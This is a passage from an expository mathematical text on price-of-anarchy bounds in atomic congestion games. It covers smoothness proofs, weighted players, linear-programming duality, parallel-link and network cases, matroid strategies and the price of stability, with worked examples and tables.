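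No other constants $\lambda$ and $\mu$ give a smaller bound. Multiplying the two conditions by the same weights, 11/12 and 1/12, and adding them gives $\lambda + \tfrac{115}{12}\mu \ge \tfrac{115}{12}$, which is the same as $\lambda/(1-\mu) \ge \tfrac{115}{12}$.

As in the three-player game, every step of the smoothness proof must hold with equality, or the ratio would fall below the bound. The players must therefore be indifferent between their two strategies, which can share no resource with a positive cost. Every resource that contributes to the cost must also have a pair of loads that makes its condition an equality. For quadratic costs, the only such pairs are two users against one and three against one, so one cycle cannot reach the bound. Roughgarden shows that two cycles are needed in general.

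### Cost functions that are not polynomials

The recipe works for any cost function. Take $c(x) = \sqrt{x}$, where each additional user raises the cost by less than the one before. The best corner again comes from one and two users at the equilibrium against one in the optimum:

$$\lambda + \mu \ge \sqrt2, \qquad \lambda + 2\sqrt2\,\mu \ge \sqrt3.$$

It lies at about $(1.240, 0.174)$, so the exact worst ratio is about 1.50, compared with 2.5 for $c(x) = x$. With many cost functions, we have to compare more lines, but a computer can do this quickly if the set of functions is finite and the loads are bounded.

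Some sets of cost functions have no finite bound. Suppose each resource costs $x!$ at load $x$. There are $n+1$ players and $n+1$ resources, and each player can use either its own resource or all the others. If everyone uses all the others, each resource has $n$ users and each player has a cost of $n \cdot n!$. A player who switched alone to its own resource would have a higher cost, $(n+1)!$, so this is an equilibrium. If everyone uses their own resource, each player has a cost of 1. The ratio of the equilibrium cost to this cost is therefore $n \cdot n!$, which is 18 for four players and grows without limit as $n$ increases.

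The ratio can even be infinite in a single game. If each resource costs 0 for one user and 1 for two or more, the three-player game still has its bad equilibrium, but its optimum has cost 0.

Roughgarden extends the construction to infinite sets of cost functions and unlimited loads by applying it to larger and larger finite parts of the set. The ratios of the resulting games approach the best smoothness bound, though any single game may not reach it. If some links have zero cost, the two cycles can be realised as a ring road with traffic in both directions, so the games need not have an artificial structure.

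### Polynomial costs

Aland, Dumrauf and colleagues found the exact worst ratios for polynomial costs with non-negative coefficients in 2006. Let $d$ be the highest degree, and let $\Phi_d$ be the positive number with

$$(\Phi_d + 1)^d = \Phi_d^{\,d+1}.$$

If a resource costs $x^d$ and has one user in the optimum, $\Phi_d$ is the equilibrium load at which staying and switching cost the same. It is never a whole number for the degrees below, so with equal weights the worst game combines the whole numbers on either side of it. If $k$ is the whole part of $\Phi_d$, the two conditions are

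$$(k+1)^d \le \lambda + \mu k^{d+1}, \qquad (k+2)^d \le \lambda + \mu (k+1)^{d+1}.$$

Solving them as equalities gives the bound for equal weights. For different weights the bound is $\Phi_d^{\,d+1}$.

| Degree | $\Phi_d$ | Users at the equilibrium | Equal weights | Different weights | Negligibly small players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.618 | 1 and 2 | 2.5 | 2.618 | 1.333 |
| 2 | 2.148 | 2 and 3 | 9.583 | 9.909 | 1.626 |
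| 3 | 2.630 | 2 and 3 | 41.54 | 47.82 | 1.896 |
| 4 | 3.080 | 3 and 4 | 267.6 | 277.0 | 2.151 |

The size of the players matters far more than whether their weights are equal. With costs of $x^4$, a fourth user raises the cost of a resource from 81 to 256, so a very expensive outcome can be stable because leaving it is expensive too. A negligibly small player doesn't noticeably change the cost of a resource by moving to it. Weights make the most difference at degree 3, where $\Phi_d$ is far from a whole number.

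### Weighted players

With different weights, the $+1$ becomes the joining player's weight, which is at most the optimal load $x^*$. The condition is then

$$c(x + x^*)\,x^* \le \lambda\, c(x^*)\,x^* + \mu\, c(x)\,x,$$

and it must hold for all real loads $x \ge 0$ and $x^* > 0$. Bhawalkar and colleagues proved that the best bound from this condition is exact if the set of cost functions is closed under dilation, meaning that whenever it contains $c(x)$ it also contains $c(rx)$ for every $r > 0$. The polynomials in the table meet this requirement.

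Their worst games are structured as trees, and each player chooses between one node and that node's children. For affine costs, the tree can be a path, because a single condition is enough to make players indifferent. Number the players from 0 to $K-1$ and the resources from 0 to $K$. Player $i$ has weight $\varphi^i$, where $\varphi \approx 1.618$ is the golden ratio, and can use resource $i$ or resource $i+1$. Resource $i$ costs $x/\varphi^{2i}$ at load $x$, except that resource $K$ has the same cost function as resource $K-1$.

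Suppose each player uses its lower-numbered resource. Player $i$ is alone there and has a cost of $\varphi^{-i}$ per unit of weight. If it moved up, it would join player $i+1$, and the load would be $\varphi^i + \varphi^{i+1} = \varphi^{i+2}$. The cost per unit would still be $\varphi^{-i}$, so the player would gain nothing. The last player would also gain nothing, because it would move to an empty resource with the same cost function. Each player's weight times its cost per unit is 1, so the total cost is $K$.

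If all players use their higher-numbered resources instead, each except the last has a cost of $\varphi^{-2} \approx 0.38$, and the last still has a cost of 1. The ratio is about 2.25 for ten players and 2.58 for a hundred, and it approaches 2.618 as the number of players grows. The loads in such a game differ by huge factors, but every player must face the same trade-off. Closure under dilation ensures that the set contains suitable cost functions for every size of load.

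Bhawalkar and colleagues also extend two results beyond affine costs. Games on parallel links that every player can use approach the worst ratio for weighted players with polynomial costs of any degree. When players have equal weights, symmetric games approach the general bound for any set of cost functions.

### The worst game as a linear program

We can also look for the worst game directly. Bilò (2011), in *A Unifying Tool for Bounding the Quality of Non-Cooperative Solutions*, fixes the players' strategies at the equilibrium and in the optimum, and therefore all the loads, and treats the cost coefficients of the resources as unknowns. For affine costs we can assume that each resource costs $a_e x$, since a constant cost $b$ has the same effect as a private resource of cost $bx$ for each user. The task is then to maximise the equilibrium cost

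$$\sum_e a_e x_e^2$$

over all coefficients $a_e \ge 0$, subject to

$$\sum_{e \in s_i} a_e x_e \le \sum_{e \in s^*_i} a_e (x_e + 1) \quad\text{for every player } i, \qquad \sum_e a_e (x^*_e)^2 = 1.$$

The first constraint is the no-deviation inequality, and the second sets the cost of the optimum to 1. The loads are fixed numbers, so everything is linear in the coefficients.

Every linear program of this kind has a dual program, whose solutions give upper bounds on the maximum. Here a dual solution assigns a multiplier $y_i \ge 0$ to each player's inequality. Suppose all multipliers equal $y$. At an equilibrium, we can add $y$ times each player's loss from switching to the total cost without lowering it:

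$$\sum_e a_e x_e^2 \le \sum_e a_e\big[(1-y)\,x_e^2 + y\,x^*_e(x_e+1)\big].$$

If the bracket is at most $\gamma\,(x^*_e)^2$ for every resource, the equilibrium costs at most $\gamma$ times the optimum. Bilò chooses $y = \tfrac32$ and $\gamma = \tfrac52$, and the requirement becomes

$$\tfrac32\, x^*_e(x_e+1) \le \tfrac52\,(x^*_e)^2 + \tfrac12\, x_e^2.$$

Dividing by 3/2 turns this into the integer lemma. In general, smoothness constants $\lambda$ and $\mu$ correspond to $y = 1/(1-\mu)$ and $\gamma = \lambda/(1-\mu)$, so every smoothness proof is a dual solution.

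Duality also tells us what a game must look like to reach the bound. A resource can have a positive coefficient only if its requirement holds with equality. For affine costs, it must therefore have one or two users at the equilibrium and one in the optimum. Bilò used this to find a game with three resources that reaches 5/2, half as many as in the two-cycle game. The resources $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ cost $5x$, $2x$ and $3x$:

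| Player | Equilibrium | Optimum | Cost at the equilibrium | Cost after switching alone | Cost in the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $e_1, e_2$ | $e_3$ | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| 2 | $e_2, e_3$ | $e_1$ | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | $e_3$ | $e_2$ | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Total | | | 25 | | 10 |

Changing the constraints gives bounds for other outcomes. For near-equilibria with tolerance $\varepsilon$, the bound is $\psi^2$ when players have different weights, where $\psi$ is the positive solution of $\psi^2 = (1+\varepsilon)(\psi+1)$. At $\varepsilon = \tfrac13$, $\psi = 2$ and the bound is 4, the same as for equal weights. If players with equal weights arrive one at a time, each choosing its lowest-cost strategy on arrival and never changing it, the total cost is at most $2 + \sqrt5 \approx 4.24$ times the optimum.

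To bound the cost of the best equilibrium, Bilò adds the constraint that its potential is at most that of the optimum. This gives upper bounds on the price of stability of 2.362 for quadratic costs and 3.321 for cubic costs, compared with ratios of 9.583 and 41.54 for the worst equilibrium. The upper bounds may not be exact, because nobody knows a set of linear constraints that describes the best equilibrium precisely.

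*On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* uses the same kind of program for the stability margin, and Cheng and Jiang obtained their upper bounds on the cost of near-equilibria from a dual program.

### One game instead of a class

A smoothness bound that is tight for a class of games can still be poor for a particular game in that class. In *The Limits of Smoothness*, Nadav and Roughgarden fix the game and treat the probabilities of its outcomes as the unknowns. The best smoothness bound then equals the worst expected cost, relative to the optimum, of any distribution in which the players' expected savings from switching to their strategies in the optimum add up to at most zero. Such a distribution may let one player gain a lot by switching if the others would lose at least as much in total. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player can gain by switching,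 so the worst cost may be lower. We can use this stronger condition by giving each player a separate multiplier.

A variant of their example shows how much this can help. Two jobs, of sizes 2 and 1, each choose one of two machines. On machine 1, each job's cost equals the machine's load. On machine 2, the cost is 1 at load 1, 2 at load 2 and 100 at load 3. The optimum puts the large job on machine 1 and the small job on machine 2, for a total cost of 3.

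| Outcome | Total cost | Large job's saving from moving to machine 1 | Small job's saving from moving to machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on machine 1 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Large on 1, small on 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Large on 2, small on 1 | 3 | −1 | −99 |
| Both on machine 2 | 200 | 98 | 0 |

Here a negative saving is a loss, and a job already on the named machine saves 0. If the large job's saving is multiplied by 2 and the small job's by 0, the total cost in every outcome is at most 6 plus the weighted saving. In the last row, for example, $200 \le 6 + 2 \cdot 98$. At a coarse correlated equilibrium, neither job's expected saving is positive, so the expected cost is at most 6, which is twice the optimum.

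Smoothness requires equal multipliers. A multiplier near 2 would help with the last row, but it would also double the small job's loss of 99 in the third row. The best common multiplier is slightly below 1 and gives a bound of about 34. Nadav and Roughgarden show that this gap can be arbitrarily large but disappears in symmetric games.

### Recent uses of duality

In scheduling, the unknowns can be the sizes of the jobs. Berger, Rouhani and Schröder (2024), in *An improved bound for the price of anarchy for related machine scheduling*, study machines of different speeds that each run their shortest job first. A job's cost is its own completion time, and the social cost is the sum of the completion times, so their results do not concern the makespan. An earlier dual solution gave every job's no-deviation inequality a multiplier of 1 and proved a bound of 2. Berger and colleagues keep these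 multipliers and add some for the constraints that put the jobs in order of size. For $m$ machines this lowers the bound to

$$2 - \frac{1}{2(2m-1)},$$

which is 1.9 for three machines. For two machines they prove a bound of 3/2, while the worst known example has a ratio of only 1.188. Over all numbers of machines, the worst ratio is at least $e/(e-1) \approx 1.58$. Unlike the bounds for congestion games, these may still be improved.

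Singh and Brown (2026), in *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games*, give an exact program for a problem in which each agent sees only some of the others' choices. A designer sets the rule for the agents' payoffs and wants them to choose resources that make the total value as high as possible. The paper's ratio divides the value of the worst equilibrium by the optimal value, so it is at most 1 and higher is better.

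Singh and Brown group together agents who see, and are seen by, the same other agents. Their program has one constraint per group, which adds up the no-deviation inequalities of all its members. This sum could hold even if one member would gain by switching, because another would lose. To rule this out, they divide the resources into equal copies and arrange them in a circle for each group, much as in Roughgarden's construction. Every member of a group is then in the same position, so if the sum of their inequalities holds, each inequality holds.

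Suppose a resource has the same value however many agents choose it. With full information, the best payoff rule guarantees $1 - 1/e \approx 0.63$ of the optimal value. If even one agent cannot see another's choice, no rule guarantees more than half. A rule that gives each agent the value it adds to the choices it can see still guarantees half, provided that in every pair of agents at least one sees the other.

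Kashaev (2025), in *Price of Anarchy for Congestion and Scheduling Games via Vector Fitting*, uses duality to bound the optimal cost from below. In the games he studies, the total cost depends on products of pairs of the players' choices. He replaces each choice by a vector and each product by an inner product, which gives a semidefinite program. The program's minimum is at most the optimal cost, and the value of any solution of its dual is at most that minimum. Kashaev constructs a dual solution from the equilibrium and shows that its value is at least a fixed fraction of the equilibrium cost.

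He applies this method, called dual fitting, to games in which players have weights and each resource processes its users according to a rule. The social cost is the weighted sum of the completion times. Smith's Rule runs the jobs in order of processing time divided by weight. Proportional Sharing runs all unfinished jobs at once and divides the machine's time by weight. Rand chooses a random order in which jobs with a lower ratio of processing time to weight are more likely to come first. Suppose two jobs of equal weight, with processing times of 1 and 3, share a machine:

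| Rule | Short job finishes | Long job finishes | Sum | Bound on the equilibrium cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's Rule | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Proportional Sharing | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2.618 |
| Rand (expected times) | 1.75 | 3.75 | 5.5 | 32/15, about 2.133 |

The last column compares the worst equilibrium under each rule with the best schedule under Smith's Rule. Smith's Rule gives the lowest sum for any fixed assignment of jobs to machines, but it has the highest bound. Under this rule, the short job finishes at time 1 whether or not it shares a machine with the long job, so it has no incentive to avoid delaying the long job. Under the other two rules, the short job must wait for part of the long one, which gives it an incentive to choose a different machine.

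Researchers proved these three bounds for machine scheduling in 2011, and Kashaev extends them to congestion games, in which a player may need several resources. He also lowers the bound for Rand from 32/15 to 2 when each player's processing time is proportional to its weight on every resource it can use, or when the comparison is with the best outcome under Rand itself. The same semidefinite program gives another proof of the 2.618 bound for weighted players with affine costs.

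## Where deviations to the optimum give too weak a bound

A smoothness proof uses only each player's deviation to its strategy in the optimum. For some games, this gives too weak a bound for pure equilibria. Suppose $n$ players of equal weight each choose one of several parallel links, all open to everyone, with affine costs. The price of anarchy for pure equilibria is 4/3, but a smoothness bound must also hold for mixed equilibria. If the $n$ players choose uniformly at random among $n$ links that cost $x$ at load $x$, they are in a mixed equilibrium whose expected cost is $2 - 1/n$ times the optimum. This ratio is already 3/2 for two players and approaches 2 as $n$ grows, so no smoothness bound for parallel links with any number of players can be below 2.

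### From overused to underused links

The proof of 4/3 compares the loads $x_e$ at a pure equilibrium $s$ with the loads $x^*_e$ in an optimum $s^*$. Call a link overused if $x_e > x^*_e$ and underused if $x_e < x^*_e$. A player on an overused link $e$ would not gain by moving to an underused link $r$, so

$$c_e(x_e) \le c_r(x_r + 1).$$

Every player uses exactly one link in both outcomes, so the overused links have as many surplus users as the underused links lack. We can therefore match each surplus user with a vacancy and add up the inequalities. Define

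$$\Delta = \sum_{e:\,x_e > x^*_e} (x_e - x^*_e)\,c_e(x_e) \;-\; \sum_{e:\,x_e < x^*_e} (x^*_e - x_e)\,c_e(x_e+1).$$

On parallel links, $\Delta \le 0$ at every pure equilibrium.

The rest of the proof works for any two outcomes. On an overused link, split the cost $x_e c_e(x_e)$ into $x^*_e c_e(x_e)$ and $(x_e - x^*_e)c_e(x_e)$. The first part is at most $x^*_e c_e(x^*_e) + \tfrac14 x_e c_e(x_e)$, by the estimate that gave 4/3 for negligibly small players. On an underused link, $x_e + 1 \le x^*_e$ because loads are whole numbers, and therefore

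$$x_e c_e(x_e) \le x_e c_e(x^*_e) \le x^*_e c_e(x^*_e) - (x^*_e - x_e)\,c_e(x_e+1).$$

Adding up over all links gives

$$C(s) \le C(s^*) + \tfrac14\, C(s) + \Delta,$$

and with $\Delta \le 0$ this becomes $C(s) \le \tfrac43 C(s^*)$. In the two-link game, link A has one surplus user and link B one vacancy, both sides of the no-deviation inequality are 2, and every step is exact.

This argument comes from *Congestion Games with Linearly Independent Paths* (Fotakis, 2008), which credits Lücking and colleagues with the first proof for linear costs. It uses three facts that the smoothness proof does not need: every player may use every link, every strategy contains the same number of links, and the deviation leads to a link that is underused at this particular equilibrium. The third fact fails when players randomise. If both coin tosses pick the same link, the inequality would require $2 \le 1$.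 Each player would like to move to the empty link, but had to choose before knowing which link would be empty.

For other cost functions, the constant $\beta$ from the analysis of negligibly small players replaces the 1/4, and the bound is again $1/(1-\beta)$. So with quadratic costs, the worst ratio on parallel links is 1.626, compared with 9.583 when players choose sets of resources.

Other restrictions on the strategies help less or not at all. The table gives the worst ratios for affine costs when players have equal weights and all choose from the same list of strategies.

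| What each player chooses | Worst ratio for pure equilibria |
|---|---|
| One of several parallel links | 4/3 |
| Any $k$ of the resources | at most 1.413 |
| A route through a series-parallel network | between 1.421 and 2 |
| A basis of a paving matroid | between 1.444 and 2.429 |
| A spanning tree of a graph | 5/2 |
| A route through an arbitrary network | 5/2 |

### Single resources with different options or weights

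If each player still uses a single resource but must choose it from its own list, the worst ratio returns to 5/2. Surplus users may then be unable to reach the vacancies, so $\Delta$ can be positive.

A game whose resources are the nodes of a tree shows this. Each edge belongs to one player, who can use the node at either end. All players use the end nearer the root at the equilibrium and the other end in the optimum. In the upper part of the tree, every node has two children and so has two users at the equilibrium. In the lower part, every node has one child and one user. A node costs $ax$ at load $x$, and $a$ falls by a third from one level to the next in the upper part and by half in the lower part. A player in the upper part has a cost of $2a$ and would have the same cost, $3 \cdot \tfrac23 a = 2a$, as the third user of the next node. A player in the lower part has a cost of $a$ and would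 also have the same cost, $2 \cdot \tfrac12 a = a$, as the second user of the next node. If $a$ stays the same from the last level of the upper part to the first level of the lower part, and from the second-to-last node of each branch to the last, the players on those edges are indifferent too.

As both parts of the tree grow deeper, each part's share of the optimal cost approaches one half. The equilibrium costs four times as much as the optimum in the upper part and the same as the optimum in the lower part, so the overall ratio approaches $(4+1)/2 = 5/2$. The two parts correspond to the two kinds of resource in the three-player game.

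The tree needs resources with very different costs. With identical resources, the worst ratio is only about 2.012. Bilò and Vinci credit this result to Suri, Tóth and Zhou together with Caragiannis and colleagues.

Identical resources make an even bigger difference when players have different weights. On parallel links that are open to everyone, weighted players can reach 2.618 if the links differ, but only 9/8 if all links cost $x$ at load $x$. The smaller bound follows from the makespan argument for identical machines. Let $L$ be the largest load at the equilibrium, $m$ the number of links and $W$ the total weight. If the fullest link has at least two players, every load lies between $L/2$ and $L$, so $(x_e - \tfrac{L}{2})(L - x_e) \ge 0$. Adding this up over the links gives

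$$C(s) = \sum_e x_e^2 \le \tfrac32 LW - \tfrac12 mL^2 \le \frac{9}{8}\cdot\frac{W^2}{m}.$$

The last step holds because the middle expression is largest at $L = 3W/(2m)$. The optimum costs at least $W^2/m$, which is the cost when all loads are equal. If the fullest link has only one player, we can remove the link and the player from the game without lowering the ratio, and repeat until the argument applies.

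The three-machine example with the worst makespan also reaches this bound. Its loads are 2, 1 and 1 at equilibrium and 4/3 each at the optimum, so the total costs are 6 and 16/3.

### Routes through a network

On a network, a player who leaves an overused link may have to change several others. Fotakis shows that the argument for parallel links still works if all players share an origin and a destination and every route contains a link that no other route uses. The difference between the equilibrium loads and the optimal loads then breaks up into loops, each made of an overused segment and an underused segment with the same endpoints. In these networks, some player travels along the whole overused segment, and that player's no-deviation inequality compares the two segments. Hence $\Delta \le 0$, and the bound is again 4/3.

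A slightly richer network breaks this argument. In Fotakis's example, three players travel through three stages, each with two parallel links that cost $x$. A bypass from the origin to the destination costs $5x$. Suppose that at every stage two players share one link and the third has the other to itself, with a different player alone each time:

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Cost | Cost on the bypass |
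|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | shared | shared | alone | 5 | 5 |
| Player 2 | shared | alone | shared | 5 | 5 |
| Player 3 | alone | shared | shared | 5 | 5 |

No player gains by moving, so this is an equilibrium with a total cost of 15. In the optimum, one player takes the bypass and the total cost is $5 + 3 + 3 = 11$. The ratio is 15/11, or about 1.364.

The overused segment here is the three shared links, which together cost 6, while the bypass costs 5. A player who used all three shared links would leave, but no player does, so no inequality rules out $\Delta = 6 - 5 = 1$. The loads alone do not determine whether an outcome is an equilibrium. If two players used all three shared links and the third player had the other three links to itself, every load would be the same as here, but the first two players would want to switch to the bypass.

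This network is series-parallel, which means that we can build it from single links by joining smaller networks end to end or side by side. Hao and Michini (2020), in *The Price of Anarchy in Series-Parallel Network Congestion Games*, prove that with affine costs $\Delta$ is at most $\tfrac14 C(s)$ on any such network if all players share an origin and a destination. Substituting this into the general inequality gives

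$$C(s) \le C(s^*) + \tfrac14 C(s) + \tfrac14 C(s), \qquad\text{so}\qquad C(s) \le 2\,C(s^*).$$

To bound $\Delta$, the proof ignores which player takes which route and divides the equilibrium loads into routes greedily. It removes the most expensive route at the current costs, then the most expensive route in what remains, and so on until there is one route per player. In the example, the greedy routes cost 6, 6 and 3. Let $p_i$ be the cost of the $i$-th route removed, and $N$ the number of players. The rest of the proof has three steps.

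1. Each greedy route costs at least half the average of those before it. One more user can at most double an affine cost, so if a route were cheaper than this, some player elsewhere would gain by switching to it. With $S_i = p_1 + \dots + p_i$, this means that $S_{i+1} \ge \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2i}\right) S_i$.

2. The $m$ most expensive greedy routes therefore have a limited share of the total cost. Going from $S_N = C(s)$ back down to $S_m$ multiplies the sum by at most $\tfrac{2i}{2i+1}$ at each step. The square of this factor is at most $\tfrac{i}{i+1}$, and the product of these fractions from $i = m$ to $N-1$ is $m/N$. Hence $S_m \le \sqrt{m/N}\;C(s)$.

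3. No player can join any route at less than the average cost $C(s)/N$, because a player with at least the average cost would otherwise switch to it. If every overused segment is a complete route, $\Delta$ is therefore at most the total amount by which these routes exceed the average. The greedy division makes this excess as large as possible. If $m$ greedy routes cost more than the average, we get

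$$\Delta \le S_m - \frac{m}{N}\,C(s) \le \left(\sqrt{\frac mN} - \frac mN\right) C(s) \le \tfrac14\,C(s).$$

When some overused segments are only parts of routes, Hao and Michini shrink pieces of the network until every overused segment is a complete route. This shrinking does not lower $\Delta/C(s)$.

The worst examples they found approach a ratio of $27/19 \approx 1.421$, so the exact value for affine costs lies between this and 2. For polynomial costs of degree $d$, they later proved a bound of $2^{d+1} - 1$. This is 7 for quadratic costs and 31 for degree 4, compared with general bounds of 9.58 and 267.6.

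On arbitrary networks, a common origin and destination does not improve the bound when there are many players. *The Inefficiency of Nash and Subgame Perfect Equilibria for Network Routing* (Correa, de Jong and colleagues) studies the bound $(5N-2)/(2N+1)$ for symmetric games and gives networks that reach it. Each consists of $N$ separate routes with additional links between them, which a series-parallel network cannot have. *Inefficiency of pure Nash equilibria in network congestion games* (Hao and Michini, 2023) extends the negative result to polynomial costs, for which networks with a single origin and destination are as bad as networks with many.

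### Strategies that allow one-for-one exchanges

In a matroid game, each player's strategies are the bases of a matroid. All bases have the same size, and for any two bases $B$ and $B'$ we can pair their elements so that replacing any one element of $B$ by its partner in $B'$ gives a basis. The spanning trees of a graph are an example, with links as the elements. A player can thus deviate by replacing a single element and keeping the rest of its strategy.

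The pairing splits each player's move from its equilibrium strategy to its strategy in the optimum into separate replacements. Together, all players' replacements form chains that lead from overused to underused resources. Hao and Michini (2023) prove in *Price of Anarchy in Paving Matroid Congestion Games* that if the first resource in every chain costs at most $\alpha$ times what the last would cost with one more user, the price of anarchy is at most $\alpha/(1-\beta)$. On parallel links, $\alpha$ is 1. In a longer chain, different players make the replacements, so their inequalities may not connect directly, and $\alpha$ may have to be larger.

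Games in which each player picks any $k$ resources show how the inequalities connect. Let $z$ be the largest factor by which one more user can raise the cost of a resource already in use, which is 2 for affine costs. Take an overused resource $u$ and an underused resource $v$. Some player $i$ does not use $v$, because $v$ has fewer users than in the optimum. At equilibrium, player $i$ cannot gain by replacing one of its resources with $v$, so each of them costs at most $c_v(x_v+1)$. If player $i$ uses $u$, this gives the bound we need, $c_u(x_u) \le c_v(x_v+1)$.

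Otherwise, take a player $j$ who uses $u$. If $j$ does not use $v$, it could replace $u$ with $v$ directly. If $j$ uses both, then $j$ has two resources that $i$ lacks. Since both players have $k$ resources, $i$ also has some resource $r$ that $j$ lacks. Player $j$ would not gain by replacing $u$ with $r$, and therefore

$$c_u(x_u) \le c_r(x_r+1) \le z\,c_r(x_r) \le z\,c_v(x_v+1).$$

So $\alpha = z$ works, and the bound is $z/(1-\beta)$. For polynomial costs of degree $d$, $z = 2^d$:

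| Highest degree | Any $k$ resources, bound $z/(1-\beta)$ | Unrestricted strategies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.67 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 6.50 | 9.58 |
| 3 | 15.2 | 41.5 |
| 4 | 34.4 | 267.6 |

For affine costs, this bound is worse than the general one, but a finer analysis of the chains gives a much better bound. Hao and Michini report that de Jong and colleagues lowered the bound for affine costs to 1.4131 and found that the exact value tends to 1.35188 as the number of players grows. For high degrees $d$, the worst ratio grows at least as fast as $2^d$, which leaves a gap of order $d/\ln d$ to the upper bound.

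Paving matroids allow slightly less freedom. Any set with fewer elements than a basis can be part of a basis, but some sets with as many elements as a basis are not bases. For these games, Hao and Michini prove a bound with $\alpha = z^2$, which improves on the general bound for polynomials of degree 6 and above. For affine costs, a separate argument gives $17/7 \approx 2.429$, slightly below 5/2. Their worst example has a ratio of $13/9 \approx 1.444$, which exceeds 1.4131, so paving matroids allow strictly worse equilibria than a free choice of $k$ resources. Mathematicians conjecture that almost all matroids are paving, so closing the gap between 13/9 and 17/7 would settle the worst case for what may be almost all matroids.

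But the exchange property alone does not lower the bound. Fokkema, Hoeksma and Uetz (2024), in *Price of Anarchy for Graphic Matroid Congestion Games*, construct graphs on which players who choose spanning trees do as badly as players in the worst symmetric games. The ratios are 8/5, 13/7 and 2 for two, three and four players, and they approach 5/2 as the number of players grows. For a fixed number of players above four, it is still open whether spanning trees or other matroids can reach the symmetric bound.

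### Bounding the best equilibrium

The no-deviation inequalities hold at every equilibrium, so a bound derived from them alone also applies to the worst one. For affine congestion games, such a bound can't be below 5/2. To show that the best equilibrium is closer to the optimum, we need a fact that singles out a good equilibrium.

Rosenthal's potential provides one. Improving moves lower it, so players who start from an optimum $s^*$ end at an equilibrium $s$ with $\Phi(s) \le \Phi(s^*)$. With affine costs, the potential is

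$$\Phi(s) = \sum_e \left[\tfrac12 a_e(x_e^2 + x_e) + b_e x_e\right],$$

which is at least half of the total cost and at most all of it. It follows that

$$C(s) \le 2\,\Phi(s) \le 2\,\Phi(s^*) \le 2\,C(s^*),$$

so the price of stability is at most 2. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) applies the same argument to players who give weight $\alpha$ to the total cost and $1-\alpha$ to their own. The potential then lies closer to the total cost, and the bound falls to $2/(1+\alpha)$.

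The factor of 2 uses the potential but not the fact that $s$ is an equilibrium. Using both gives $1 + 1/\sqrt3 \approx 1.577$, the value that the formula of Christodoulou and colleagues for near-equilibria takes at zero tolerance. Write $\kappa = 1/\sqrt3$. Neither bracket below is negative, the first because of the potential and the second because of the summed no-deviation inequalities:

$$C(s) \le C(s) + \big[\Phi(s^*) - \Phi(s)\big] + \kappa\Big[\sum_e x^*_e\,c_e(x_e+1) - C(s)\Big].$$

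We now compare the right side with the optimum one resource at a time. The constant part $b$ of a cost contributes $(1+\kappa)\,b x^* - \kappa\,b x$, which is at most $(1+\kappa)\,b x^*$. For the part that grows with load, we need

$$x^2 + \tfrac12\big(x^{*2} + x^* - x^2 - x\big) + \kappa\big(x^*(x+1) - x^2\big) \le (1+\kappa)\,x^{*2}.$$

If $x^* = 1$, the right side exceeds the left by $(\kappa - \tfrac12)\,x(x-1)$. This is zero at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ and positive for every larger whole number. If $x^* = 0$, the difference is $(\kappa - \tfrac12)x^2 + \tfrac12 x$, which is never negative. If $x^* \ge 2$, the difference is at least $0.78\,x^* - 0.81$ for every real $x$, so it is positive. Adding up over the resources gives

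$$C(s) \le \left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt3}\right) C(s^*).$$

As in the 5/2 proof, whole numbers matter, because the inequality fails at $x^* = 1$ if $x$ lies strictly between 0 and 1.

No smaller constant is possible, as the following game shows. Ten players always use a shared link that costs $x$ at load $x$, and 27 others each choose between a shared and a private strategy. The shared strategy includes the shared link, and the private strategy includes the player's own link, which always costs 24. For every ordered pair $(i, j)$ of the 27 players, player $i$'s private strategy and player $j$'s shared strategy also include a small resource that costs $x/2$ at load $x$.

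If the other 26 players all use their private strategies, a player's shared strategy costs $11 + 26 = 37$ and its private strategy costs $24 + 13 = 37$. Each time another player switches to the shared strategy, the cost of the shared link rises by 1, the cost of one small resource in the player's shared strategy falls by 1/2, and the cost of one in its private strategy rises by 1/2. The cost of both strategies therefore rises by 1/2, so the player remains indifferent whatever the others do. If the private links cost slightly more than 24, every player strictly prefers the shared strategy, so the game has only one equilibrium.

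That equilibrium costs $37^2 + 351 = 1720$. If all 27 flexible players used their private strategies, the total would be about $10^2 + 27 \cdot 24 + 351 = 1099$, so the best equilibrium costs at least 1.56 times as much as the optimum. The ratio approaches 1.577 in larger games with about 2.73 times as many flexible players as fixed ones.

On networks where all players share an origin and a destination, the bound is tighter for the best equilibrium, which costs at most 4/3 of the optimum when costs are affine. The proof starts from an equilibrium with the smallest potential and again breaks up the difference between its loads and those of the optimum into loops. Moving one unit of traffic around a loop gives another possible outcome, so it cannot lower the potential. The move changes the potential by the cost of the underused links with one more user, minus the current cost of the overused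 links. Summing over all the loops gives $\Delta \le 0$, which implies the 4/3 bound. The argument works even if no single player uses a whole overused segment. It does not apply to the equilibrium of cost 15 in the three-stage example, which has a potential of 12, because the optimum is also an equilibrium and has a potential of 11.

The same is true of matroid games. Hao and Michini credit Kleer and Schäfer with an upper bound of $1/(1-\beta)$ on the price of stability for these games. With affine costs the bound is 4/3, so a game in which players choose spanning trees always has an equilibrium that costs at most 4/3 times the optimum, although the players can end up in one that costs 5/2 times the optimum.

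### Games in which the players build the network

In network formation games, switching to the optimum can be a deviation that no player would make. Fabrikant and colleagues introduced a model in which $n$ players are the nodes of a network. Each player can buy links to others at a price $\alpha$ per link, and anyone can use a link once it exists. A player's cost is what it pays for links plus the sum of its distances to the other players, and this cost is infinite if it cannot reach some player.

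Suppose $\alpha \ge 2$ and the network is a star. At an equilibrium $s$, the player in the centre pays for all the links. In an optimum $s^*$, the other players each pay for their own link to the centre. The two networks are identical, so they have the same total cost. But if the player in the centre switches from $s$ to its strategy in $s^*$, nobody buys any links, and this hybrid outcome has infinite cost. The no-deviation inequality is true but gives no bound, which is why these games are not smooth.

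We can still bound the cost of a pure equilibrium if we choose deviations that suit the network the players have built. The first of these adds a link. Let $d$ be the largest distance between two players. If one of them bought a link to the other, it would also come closer to the players on the far half of the shortest path between them. The distances would fall by $d-1$, $d-3$, $d-5$ and so on, for a total of $\lfloor d^2/4 \rfloor$. The player has not bought this link, so

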